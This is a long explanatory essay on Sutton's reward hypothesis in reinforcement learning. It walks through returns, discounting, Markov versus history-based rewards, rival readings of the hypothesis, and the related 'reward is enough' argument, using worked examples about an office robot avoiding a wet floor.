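# The reward hypothesis: what it says and the competing ways of reading it

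## The claim and the reinforcement learning behind it

The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals that comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal called the reward. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of the field, proposed a way to understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". He wrote that it "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, a single number received at each moment. If Sutton is right, a chess player's goal of winning and a parent's hope that a child will do well have the same form. Having either goal amounts to acting so that the rewards add up, on average, to as much as possible.

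The reward hypothesis matters beyond reinforcement learning because, combined with a definition of intelligence, it implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in 1998 that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines this definition with the hypothesis. If every goal comes down to maximizing expected cumulative reward, then a machine that could maximize any reward in any environment could achieve any goal, and would therefore be intelligent in McCarthy's sense. Bowling and colleagues add in a footnote that the converse may also hold, since a system able to achieve everything people mean by goals would have to maximize expected reward at least implicitly, however it was built.

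Sutton accepts both halves of the argument. In AIhub's conversation *What is AI?* (2021), he said that a general ability to maximize reward makes a system intelligent almost by definition. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and cited McCarthy's definition with approval.

The argument requires "solve" to mean maximizing any reward in any environment. A program that plays superb backgammon maximizes only one reward in one environment. The argument also requires rewards that somebody can supply. If a reward for some goal exists in principle but nobody could write it down or compute it, Sutton's sentence may still hold for that goal, but an engineer could not use the reward to train a program.

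### Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent gets an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. For example, suppose a robot in an office building has to get back to its charger. Its observations are camera images and a battery reading, its actions are moves along the corridors, and its reward is 10 on the step that brings it to the charger and 0 on every other step.

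By the usual convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment. The robot's motors, camera and battery are therefore outside the agent, and so is the computation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. The word "received" in Sutton's sentence fits this convention, because the agent may know exactly how the reward is computed but cannot simply decide to get a 10.

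A reward also carries less information than a correction would. After a reward of 0, the robot can't tell which turn would have been better, or whether any would have been. In supervised learning, by contrast, a system trains on examples that come with the right answer. An agent that learns from reward has to try things, and sometimes give up some reward to find out whether an untried corridor is shorter.

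### Return and the discount factor

The agent's task is to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. With a plain sum, the robot's return is 10 whether it arrives on the third step or the three-thousandth, so nothing in the sum favors hurry. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight. If R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ the reward on the second and so on, the return is

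G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The reward on the first step is not discounted. With γ = 0.9, arriving on the third step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and arriving on the fifth is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but with γ = 0.9 the sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as arriving at the charger on the first step.

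A designer can also make the robot hurry by giving it a reward of −1 for every step on which it has not yet arrived. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022) summarizes a lecture on the reward hypothesis in which Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the two approaches. Without discounting, arriving on the third step gives a total of −2 and arriving on the fifth gives −4, so the quicker route wins. But if the robot can get stuck, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of never arriving makes the expected total minus infinity, so a policy with that chance scores the same as one that fails nine times in ten.

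### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Its value from a given starting point is the expected return of following it, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the robot can choose between two routes to its charger. The long corridor always gets it there on the fifth step. The short route goes through a door. If the door is open, the robot arrives on the third step; if the door is locked, it has to turn back and arrives on the ninth. The table gives the return of each outcome for two discount factors. The last row gives the value of trying the door if it is open half the time.

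| Route | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long corridor, fifth step | 6.56 | 0.63 |
| Short route, door open, third step | 8.10 | 2.50 |
| Short route, door locked, ninth step | 4.30 | 0.04 |
| Short route, door open half the time | 6.20 | 1.27 |

With γ = 0.9 the long corridor is better, 6.56 against 6.20, and stays better until the door is open about 59 percent of the time. With γ = 0.5 the robot should try the door instead, although the building, the charger and the reward of 10 are the same in both columns. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies. Sutton's sentence does not mention it, so anyone who wants to test the hypothesis has to decide whether the person with the goal may choose it. Bowling and colleagues let the discount differ from one step to the next, so that "cumulative sum" covers plain totals, long-run averages and discounted sums.

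Learning algorithms rely on the fact that the return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. On an open route with γ = 0.9, the robot's value is therefore 10 when it is one step from the charger, 0.9 × 10 = 9 at two steps, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at three. An agent that has learned these values can compare the places it could reach next and move to the one with the highest value, without planning the whole trip.

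### States, histories and Markov rewards

That shortcut works only if the agent's present situation contains everything that affects what happens next. A state is that information. If the positions of the robot and the door fix the probabilities of everything that can follow, they make up a state, and how the robot got there is irrelevant. Mathematicians call this independence from the past, given the present state, the Markov property.

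The history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. A Markov reward, such as the 10 for reaching the charger, depends only on the latest step (in Bowling and colleagues' terms, the agent's most recent experience), while a history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened. If the building manager wants the robot to pass through the kitchen before it charges, the Markov reward no longer captures the goal, because the robot can skip the kitchen and still collect the 10. Giving the 10 only if the robot went through the kitchen earlier does capture it, but that reward depends on history.

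In this case, the designer can make the reward Markov again by adding one bit to the state, "kitchen visited" or "kitchen not visited". In general, the state needs more memory than that. A robot with 10 possible observations and 4 actions has 40 combinations per step and about 102 million possible histories after five steps, and a reward that may depend on any detail of the past requires a memory that can distinguish all of them. Sutton's sentence does not specify which sort of reward it is about or who decides what goes into the state, and much of the later disagreement comes from these omissions.

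A reward expresses a goal if maximizing the reward ranks or selects behavior as the goal does. It is easy to choose a reward that fails to do this. The natural reward for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, Abel and Herrmann (2025) consider adding 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen, to give the learner feedback before the game ends. They warn that such extras can change which behavior is best. For example, a lost game in which the agent took the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns totals 0.7, while a draw without captures totals 0. This doesn't count against the reward hypothesis, which requires only that some adequate reward exists for each goal, because the plain chess reward is still available.

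### From a web page to the textbook

Later writers trace Sutton's sentence to a 2004 web page. The McGill University slides *On Tasks and Rewards* give the page's address, which ends in "rewardhypothesis", so the name seems to be about as old as the sentence. The ambition is older, since the same slides open with a 1992 remark by Sutton that reinforcement learning is in a sense "the whole AI problem in a microcosm".

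What sort of claim this was meant to be is hard to tell from the wording. "Can be well thought of" sounds like the recommendation of a useful viewpoint, while "hypothesis" suggests something that could turn out wrong. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, lean toward the first as a matter of history. They count the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field, but they take its original purpose to have been organizing thought about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done before it. (That older hypothesis, familiar from economics, treats rational choice as maximizing the average of some numerical measure of how good the outcomes are.)

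Littman offered a different formulation in a 2015 tutorial at the 2nd Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Edmonton. *Basics of Computational Reinforcement Learning*, Synced's write-up of the talk, calls it the "reinforcement-learning hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, intelligent behavior arises when an individual tries to get as much as it can of the reward signals it receives, in a complicated world that keeps changing. Littman drew two research problems from it: where the reward signals come from, and how to build algorithms that search for behaviors that maximize them.

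The lecture that Bochman summarizes came later; Bowling and colleagues date it to 2017 and cite it as a source for Sutton's sentence. Littman introduced the idea with a twist on the proverb about fishing. Giving a man a fish corresponds to ordinary programming, and teaching him to fish corresponds to supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, you give him a need for fish and leave him to work out the rest. According to Bochman's notes, Littman also raised doubts about the hypothesis. An agent that maximizes an expected sum has no aversion to risk as such. When the robot chooses a route, it considers only the average of 8.10 and 4.30, so the gap between them doesn't affect its choice. Littman also pointed out that good people don't usually pursue one goal single-mindedly. The lecture disappointed Bochman because it raised many questions and answered few.

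Most students now meet the sentence in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in almost the same words that later papers credit to the 2004 page. Sutton and Barto support it on practical grounds, with examples such as a walking robot whose reward is proportional to its forward motion, and conclude that a format that might look limiting has proved flexible. A note at the end of the chapter credits Littman with suggesting the hypothesis in a personal communication, but most later papers credit Sutton.

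### What people mean by goals, and what makes them intelligent

Littman's sentence of 2015 makes a different claim from Sutton's, though the two are easily confused because the names are often mentioned together. Littman made a claim about causes, that intelligent behavior comes from individuals that seek reward. A creature or machine that became intelligent in some other way, say purely by copying others, would count against this claim. It would not count against Sutton's, which is about what people mean by goals and purposes, as long as someone could redescribe the machine's goals as sums of reward. A counterexample to Sutton would have to be a goal that no reward expresses, whether or not any intelligent creature had ever pursued it.

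A person can hold either claim and reject the other. Suppose an engineer programmed every turn of the office robot by hand. The robot received no reward and learned nothing, so its competence did not come from seeking reward. The engineer could still describe its purpose as a reward of 10 at the charger with γ = 0.9. Conversely, a biologist might believe that reward-seeking produced all animal intelligence and still think that "keep your word, no matter what" is a goal that no running total of reward can express.

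The inference from McCarthy's definition requires Sutton's claim but not Littman's. It concerns what would be enough to build an intelligent machine, so it would hold even if animals had become intelligent in an entirely different way. Sutton's later remarks are closer to Littman's view. He told Patel that intelligence is about taking the stream of sensation, action and reward and changing the actions to increase the rewards. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, which he published with three colleagues in 2021, is also about intelligence and its abilities, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish it from the sentence about goals.

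### Four readings

Even setting Littman's sentence aside, people have read Sutton's in four ways. On the trivial reading, some reward fits any behavior, so the claim excludes nothing. The quickest illustration, from Abel and Herrmann's slides, is that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. On the false reading, the claim is precise and has counterexamples, such as those in Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) and the tasks that no Markov reward can express in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Littman co-wrote. On the conditional reading, which Bowling and colleagues defend, the claim holds exactly for goals that meet certain requirements, and the task is to list those requirements. On the substantive reading, the claim is a bet about how minds work or how people should build AI, and it could fail. Sutton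 and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed it in much this spirit at a 2023 conference session that Taha describes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

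## What "goal", "received reward" and "well thought of" can mean

Two people can accept every theorem about reward and still disagree about Sutton's sentence, because they may give its ordinary words different meanings. A single goal shows how far these meanings differ. The office robot has to reach its charger without crossing the wet floor, a part of the main hall that a cleaner has just mopped. The robot can reach the charger in three steps through the hall, but its second step lands on the wet patch. A back corridor takes five steps and a loop through the lobby takes seven, and both are dry. The robot can also stay where it is.

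### What a goal is

The simplest possible meaning of "goal" is an end state to bring about, here "robot at the charger". Sutton and Barto write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that an agent must have "a goal or goals relating to the state of the environment". An end state is easy to convert into a reward. The standard method gives a reward of 1 when the agent has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise. *Subjective functions* (2025) uses this method but lets the agent choose its own goal state.

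The end state doesn't show whether the robot crossed the wet floor, because the robot is at its charger whichever way it came. A designer could add a bit to the state to record this, as for the kitchen visit. Defining a goal by its end state also doesn't rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* illustrates this with a well-known toy world, a four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal square as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that goes straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

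Defining the goal by behavior instead takes the route into account. If a policy assigns one of four actions to each of ten locations, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies. A set of acceptable policies divides these into good and bad. For the robot, the corridor and lobby policies are good, and the hall policy and staying put are bad. An ordering of policies allows finer distinctions, for example by ranking corridor first, followed by lobby, staying put and hall. The ordering may be partial, so the designer can leave some pairs unranked.

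An ordering of histories is not enough to rank policies when chance is involved. Suppose the robot can pass beside the wet patch but sometimes skids onto it. The same policy produces a dry history on most days and a wet one on others, so comparing policies means comparing lotteries over histories, such as a 99 percent chance of arriving dry and a 1 percent chance of crossing the patch. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over probability distributions of finite histories. To rank two policies, they compare the first n steps of each, for every n, and count a policy as at least as good if its distribution is at least as good from some n onward. After three steps, the hall may look better than the corridor, because the robot that took the hall is already charging while the other is still on its way. From the fifth step on, both have arrived but only the robot that took the corridor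 is dry, so the corridor ranks higher.

Two policies can also produce the same histories and differ only in what the robot would do in a room it never enters. If a manager cares about that difference, their goal is about policies, and no ordering of histories can represent it.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behavior because that leaves too little for intelligence to do. If the goal is already a policy, the agent only has to carry it out. A manager who can sort a million policies for a robot into good and bad has already solved its navigation problem. By contrast, the manager can rank histories, preferring dry arrivals to wet ones, without knowing where the corridors are.

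*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) starts from psychology instead, and treats a goal as a mental state that combines with knowledge of the world to steer behavior. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. Experimenters test for such goals by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops running to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal and not just a habit. By the same standard, a robot programmed to take the back corridor every day follows an acceptable policy today but does not have the goal, because news about the cleaner would not change its route.

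Finally, "goal" can mean maximizing the return itself. Sutton and Barto use the word both in this sense and for an end state. In the chapter where they require goals about the state of the environment, they also describe maximizing total reward as the agent's "sole objective". In their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they write that "the agent's goal is to maximize the total amount of reward it receives", and they state the hypothesis two sentences later. On the same page, though, they tell designers to choose rewards so that "in maximizing them the agent will also achieve our goals", and they call winning "the real goal" for a chess program.

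If the goal is to maximize return, the hypothesis is true by definition, because it reduces to the claim that maximizing reward is maximizing reward. It needs an argument when the goal is something else, such as winning at chess or arriving somewhere without getting wet.

### Where the received reward comes from

In Sutton and Barto's opening examples, agents can judge their own progress from what they sense. A gazelle calf knows when it falls, and Phil, who is making breakfast, knows whether he is enjoying it. Bowling and colleagues call such goals subjective, meaning that the agent's observations contain the reward or allow the agent to compute it, not that the goal is a matter of taste. The robot's goal is subjective if the robot can recognize a wet floor with its camera.

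If the robot can't distinguish wet tiles from dry ones through its camera, someone else has to supply the reward. In what Bowling and colleagues call the objective case, a designer has preferences over a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a numerical reward. For example, a manager watching a ceiling camera could send −10 whenever the robot rolls through the puddle. Two runs in which the robot receives the same images and makes the same moves might then bring different rewards. Bowling and colleagues also have the designer do the discounting, so the agent only needs to add up the rewards. With γ = 0.9, if arrival is worth 10 and the robot arrives on the fifth step, the manager sends 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56.

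The distinction matters for goals about things the agent never observes. Suppose the wet patch is varnish, and the goal is for it to have no marks the next morning, when the robot is at its charger and cannot see the hall. The manager can look at the floor then and send the reward. If the goal belonged to the robot, the robot could not compute the reward from anything it observes. Similarly, a parent may hope that a child will do well after the parent's death, but the parent will not be there to observe this or to receive a reward. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the parent acts on present evidence about the child's prospects, and that the reward tracks this evidence. But the parent wanted the child to do well, and this reward would measure only the evidence for that.

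### What counts as "well thought of"

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 at the charger and a penalty for stepping on the wet patch, with γ = 0.9. The table shows the return of each course of action for three penalty sizes.

| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, wet, third step | 8.10 | 3.60 | −0.90 |
| Back corridor, dry, fifth step | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
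| Lobby, dry, seventh step | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot drives through the puddle. A penalty of either 5 or 10 makes the back corridor the best route, so both work if "well thought of" means that the reward and the goal have the same best behavior. But with a penalty of 5, taking the hall still scores higher than staying put, and the manager may prefer a flat battery to tracks across the floor. If so, only the penalty of 10 reproduces the manager's whole ranking. Bowling and colleagues adopt this stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank any two policies in the same order as the goal does. The lower places in the ranking matter when the best option is unavailable. If someone locks the corridor and the lobby, the robot with the penalty of 5 crosses the wet floor, while the robot with the penalty of 10 waits.

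A reward might also be a good way to think of a goal because it predicts behavior. An observer who watches the robot for a month and attributes to it a reward of 10 for charging and −10 for puddles can predict what it will do when the cleaner moves to another hall, and the prediction may succeed whatever goes on inside the robot. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* points to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward behind observed behavior but often can only narrow it to a set of rewards that fit equally well. For instance, a month of trips down the back corridor would not reveal whether the penalty is 5 or 10.

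A stronger claim is that reward causes the behavior, either as something the agent pursues or as a signal that trained it. Claims that reward predicts or causes behavior are about what agents do, while the claim that reward matches a ranking is about what they want. Bowling and colleagues rely on this difference when they discuss psychologists' findings that people choose inconsistently. Those findings show that people's behavior departs from the model of rational choice, but not that their goals have no rational expression.

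Sutton's own comments often fit a looser standard, on which the hypothesis is a good way to set up research. In AIhub's conversation, he called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal" and told Stephen Hanson that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution, meaning that a reward specifies what a learner has to achieve but leaves open how it should build models of its world. Sutton and Barto also write that their framework of states, actions and rewards may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions, and they set the search for clear exceptions as an exercise for students. One exception would not refute a research program, because an assumption can shape a field even if it does not hold for every goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think this one has shaped its field.

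### What a task is, and what can express it

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* separates the question of what a task is from the question of which learning signal can express a given task. People arguing about the hypothesis easily confuse the two. In the paper's setup, Alice, a designer, wants Bob, a learning agent, to do something. According to DeepMind's summary of the paper, Alice's task can begin as a sentence ("balance this pole"), as an imagined state of affairs such as any winning position in chess, or as a reward function. She may also know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive.

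Abel, Dabney and colleagues treat reward as an answer only to the question about signals. If Alice defines her task as a reward function, there is nothing left to express, but if she defines it as a set of acceptable policies, they can test whether a reward function expresses it by comparing the policies' values from the starting point. In the standard version of the test, all acceptable policies must share the highest value. In a weaker version, their values may differ as long as each is higher than the value of every unacceptable policy.

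The penalty of 10 passes the weaker test, because 6.56 and 5.31 both exceed 0 and −0.90. It fails the standard test, because the two dry routes do not tie. If γ were 1, they would tie at 10 each, while the hall and staying put would each get 0. But Abel, Dabney and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the environment, so Alice may not change it. She could instead add a reward of about 1.25 for the first step into the lobby, which raises that route to 6.56. She would then also need a penalty for stepping back out, because a robot that went in and out forever would get 6.56 too. Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, let the goal determine the discount, so on their account Alice may change γ if her preferences require it.

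A result about what reward can express always depends on what counts as a task. For example, Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks have no adequate Markov reward. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories of fixed length, and they test a reward by value from the start state.

### One reward for every environment, or a new one for each

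The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* state the hypothesis formally as the claim that, for any task and any environment, some reward function realizes the task in that environment. The designer may look at the environment before choosing the reward. A stronger claim is that every task has a single reward function that realizes it in every environment, so the designer can choose the reward first. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but not vice versa.

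For the robot, if nothing happens by chance and the charger itself stands on dry floor, the penalty of 10 works in every building. A robot that crosses a wet patch receives the −10 at least one step before it can collect the 10, so with γ = 0.9 its return is below zero, while a robot that stays dry never falls below zero. But suppose the hall is now wet only at the edge, and the robot can pass along it in three steps but skids onto the wet patch on the second step with probability q. Suppose also that the manager wants the lowest possible chance of crossing, and speed only after that. The hall has an expected return of 8.10 − 9q and the back corridor 6.56, so the robot takes the hall whenever q is below about 17 percent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.17 percent. A penalty above 1.71/q is large enough for any one building, but no penalty is large enough for all of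 them, because q may be smaller in the next.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove a similar result with two rooms and two actions, A and B. The agent starts in a room chosen by coin toss, and its task is to choose A in the left room and B in the right room. In one environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room, so an agent that performs the task ends up staying in the left room. A reward of 1 for each step in the left room and −1 for each step in the right room expresses the task. With γ = 0.95, performing it gives a discounted return of 20 from the left room and 18 from the right. In the other environment the actions have the opposite effects, so the same behavior keeps the agent in the right room. The same reward then gives returns of −18 and −20, which makes the desired policy the worst one available. Swapping the two rewards expresses the task in this environment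 but no longer does so in the first.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. A reward that also depends on the action can work in both environments, for example one that gives 1 for choosing A on the left or B on the right. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards of this kind too. They also show that an efficient algorithm can find a single reward that works in every environment on a finite list, whenever such a reward exists.

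Littman, Topcu, Fu and colleagues had earlier argued, in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), that rewards are excellent for controlling agents but hard to use for specifying behavior independently of the environment. They propose an intermediate language based on temporal logic, which has operators for statements about time, so a designer can write instructions such as "stay off the wet floor until you reach the charger". In their version, each operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step, so it works much like a discount factor.

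Bowling and colleagues give a way to defend the stronger claim. They state goals as preferences over histories without mentioning any environment, so a reward derived from those preferences carries over to every environment with the same observations and actions. The stronger claim also fits Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A penalty adjusted to the skid probability of one hall partly specifies how to achieve the goal.

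### Reward as the syntax of goals

In September 2026, Abel and Ho asked what a reward of 7 means, and answered with a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of expressions, and semantics, their meaning. In their account, rewards are the syntax of goals, and preferences over policies are the meaning. Connecting the two requires a rule that combines rewards over time, and over outcomes that may or may not occur, into the value of a policy. For example, they give the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4, which has a value of 5 as a plain sum, 4.02 with γ = 0.9, and 2 with γ = 0.5. A value such as 4.02 has meaning only when another policy has a higher or lower value and someone states that the higher value marks the preferred policy.

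Different rewards can therefore have the same meaning. If the manager multiplies all the robot's rewards by 7, the ranking stays the same. Abel and Ho appeal to a classic result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that preferences determine a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. When rewards arrive step by step, however, Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows only a change of scale. Suppose the manager adds 2 to the reward on every step until the robot reaches the charger, where the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the back corridor's discounted total rises to 14.75, but a robot that never arrives collects 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the addition reverses the goal.

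Some larger changes to the reward's form do preserve the best behavior. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to encourage progress. The extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged only if it is a difference in some measure of progress, so that losing progress subtracts as much reward as gaining it added. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner prepares for a marathon by trying to beat yesterday's time. If only improvement is rewarded, the runner does best by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again, forever.

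The distinction also clarifies what it means to combine goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on one occasion, and the big piece and a small pink piece on another. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. The robot must also combine its goals first, because averaging a route to the charger with one that avoids the puddle may achieve neither goal.

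Abel and Ho regard Markov reward as one goal language among many. Eight of the eleven languages in their table, including temporal logic and rewards written as programs, can express more than Markov reward can. Markov reward has the practical advantage of suiting efficient planning methods.

At one point they overstate the 2021 result, saying informally that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem covers only some environments. A single room with two buttons is a counterexample to the stronger version. The possible tasks are "press the left one", "press the right one" and "press either". Rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right express the first, 0 and 1 the second, and 1 and 1 the third.

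Treating preferences over policies as the meaning of reward also raises a difficulty. A policy that keeps the robot dry today takes it through the puddle when the cleaner moves to the back corridor. The same rewards, 10 and −10, then correspond to a different ordering of policies, so their meaning changes every time the cleaner moves. Preferences over histories would stay the same. Abel and Ho expect several reasonable answers to the question of what goals represent, which leaves room for this one.

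### The open choices

Anyone who wants to call the reward hypothesis true or false has to make a choice in each row of this table.

| Open choice | Options | For the charger and the wet floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a goal is | An end state; a set of acceptable policies; an ordering of policies; an ordering of histories or of lotteries over them; a mental state; maximizing return | At the charger; corridor and lobby good, the rest bad; corridor, lobby, staying put, hall; dry arrivals above wet ones; a state that reroutes the robot when the cleaner moves; the highest total |
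| Where the reward comes from | The agent's own observations; a designer who may see more | The robot's camera; the manager's ceiling camera |
| What the reward may depend on | The latest step; the whole history | Stepping onto the wet patch; having crossed it at any time |
| Who sets the discount factor | The environment; the goal | γ stays at 0.9; γ follows from how much the manager minds delay |
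| What "well thought of" requires | The same best behavior; the same ranking; prediction; causation; fruitful research | A penalty of 5 or 10; a penalty of 10; a forecast of tomorrow's route; a robot that avoids puddles because of the penalty; a useful way to set up the problem |
| How far one reward must reach | One environment at a time; every environment | A penalty chosen for this building; the same penalty in all buildings |

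## The case for the hypothesis as a bet about minds and machines

Sutton and his closest colleagues treat the reward hypothesis as a bet and seldom defend it with theorems. They are betting that researchers who describe every goal as one number to maximize will understand minds, and build capable machines, sooner than those who don't.

### What a single number does

An agent with several concerns still has to choose one action at a time. Suppose a squirrel can find 10 nuts an hour in an open field, with a 2 percent chance each hour that a hawk injures it, or 6 nuts an hour under a hedge, with a 0.5 percent chance. "Eat well and stay safe" doesn't settle where it should go. Scoring each place with a single number does, because the score depends on how many nuts an injury is worth. If an injury counts as a loss of 100 nuts, the field scores higher, 8 to 5.5. If it counts as a loss of 400, the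 hedge scores higher, 4 to 2.

A designer who combines many skills in one machine faces the same problem. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) recall that early researchers working on the board game Go treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and then had great trouble combining them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had a single reward, which was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every move before the end. It learned all of these skills together, and also when to sacrifice one advantage for another, because its reward depended only on their joint effect on winning.

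The same learning method then mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. Patel raised an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, that DeepMind's general method still produced a separate specialist for each game. Sutton answered that nobody had set out to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in a single world, and that chess and Atari games are just different situations in it. His answer shows that the framework allows a general agent, but it is no evidence that reward will produce one. Sutton also said in the interview that current methods are bad at transferring what they learn in one situation to another.

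Reward also removes the need for a teacher who knows the right answer. In the conversation AIhub published, Sutton contrasted reward with the control signal of a heating system. The heating system is given a target and drives the error to zero, while an agent that maximizes reward has to work out for itself what to do. Whoever supplies the reward only has to judge results, so an arbiter who plays chess badly can still judge whether AlphaZero won. A learner that relies on examples, by contrast, can hardly go far beyond them. Silver and colleagues remark that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

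### From hunger to intelligence

*Reward is enough* turns these advantages into a hypothesis about intelligence itself. Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. They argue that because the natural world is complex, an agent needs many abilities to collect much of even a simple reward. Behavior that maximizes the reward must therefore show those abilities, even though the reward doesn't specify them.

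In the paper's main example, a squirrel acts to keep its hunger as low as possible. To do so, it needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where it hid the nuts, because other animals steal them. Silver and colleagues think reward explains more than a separate account of each ability would, because a theory of vision may describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs but not why it does so.

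"Reward is enough" argues that language could arise because it helps an agent gain reward. An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can make a request gets help. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, which helps it predict the next mess, and from persuading small children to make less mess. Even an arbitrary reward might lead an agent to develop many abilities. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects could gain by learning about tides, inventing tools, recruiting people and eventually founding a pebble company.

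The reward-is-enough hypothesis goes beyond the reward hypothesis, and Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal has a reward that represents it. According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, an agent pursuing one such reward develops the abilities of intelligence as means of maximizing it. Neither claim implies the other. If no reward could express "keep your word, no matter what", a reward based on hunger might still be enough to produce intelligence. And if every goal had its reward, maximizing most of them might still take very little intelligence. Silver and colleagues also set aside the easy version of their claim, in which a designer rewards each ability directly, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. They mean that grammar would appear because it helps the agent with something else.

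"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that a powerful system that learns by trial and error, placed in a rich enough environment, will in practice become generally intelligent. This is a further step, because the best possible behavior may require abilities that no actual learner would discover.

The squirrel example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Real squirrels get hungry and live in the natural world, yet they don't develop language or other distinctively human abilities. Silver and colleagues can reply that an agent's machinery limits what it can do, and that a squirrel with a larger brain would get more nuts. But then the machinery explains much of the difference between squirrels and people, and the reward explains less. Their hypothesis would be in doubt if some central ability turned out not to help an agent gain any ordinary reward, or if capable learners in rich environments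 kept settling for simple tricks. These tests would not settle whether real animals maximize a single quantity at all.

### Weights and attitudes to risk

Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse preferences. The hawk example shows how the weights work. Peter Vamplew and colleagues have objected, however, that one number is not enough for agents with several objectives. Representing risk preferences takes an extra step, because an agent that maximizes the expected total number of nuts considers only the average.

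Suppose the squirrel can be sure of having 100 nuts by winter, or can take an even chance of 40 or 180. The gamble averages 110 nuts, so a squirrel with a reward of 1 per nut takes it. If the total reward is instead the square root of the number of nuts in store, the safe option is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 9.87, the average of 6.32 and 13.42, so the squirrel takes the safe option. It is cautious because each extra nut adds less reward than the one before. The 41st nut adds about 0.079 and the 181st only about 0.037, so losing nuts from a small store lowers the reward more than adding the same number to a large store raises it.

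Expected reward can therefore account for a dislike of risk. But the reward for a nut then depends on how many the squirrel already has, so the state has to include that number.

### Sutton on minds, morals and language models

Sutton said in 2021 that maximizing reward makes a system intelligent "almost by definition." This follows from McCarthy's definition of intelligence if goals are equated with rewards, so the bet is about what a system needs in order to maximize reward. Stephen Hanson, who interviewed Sutton and came to the subject from research on animal behavior, complained that the theory left out internal models of the world. Sutton replied that an agent needs a model to get reward, so reward is enough to drive the agent to create one. He also insisted that intelligence comes in degrees and counted cats as really intelligent.

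The hypothesis reminded Hanson of behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by stimuli and rewards without referring to the mind. Sutton answered that reinforcement learning studies what happens inside the mind. He accepted the charge of reductionism more readily. He said that people may be very complicated reward maximizers in a very complicated world, but "that reduction does not demean us".

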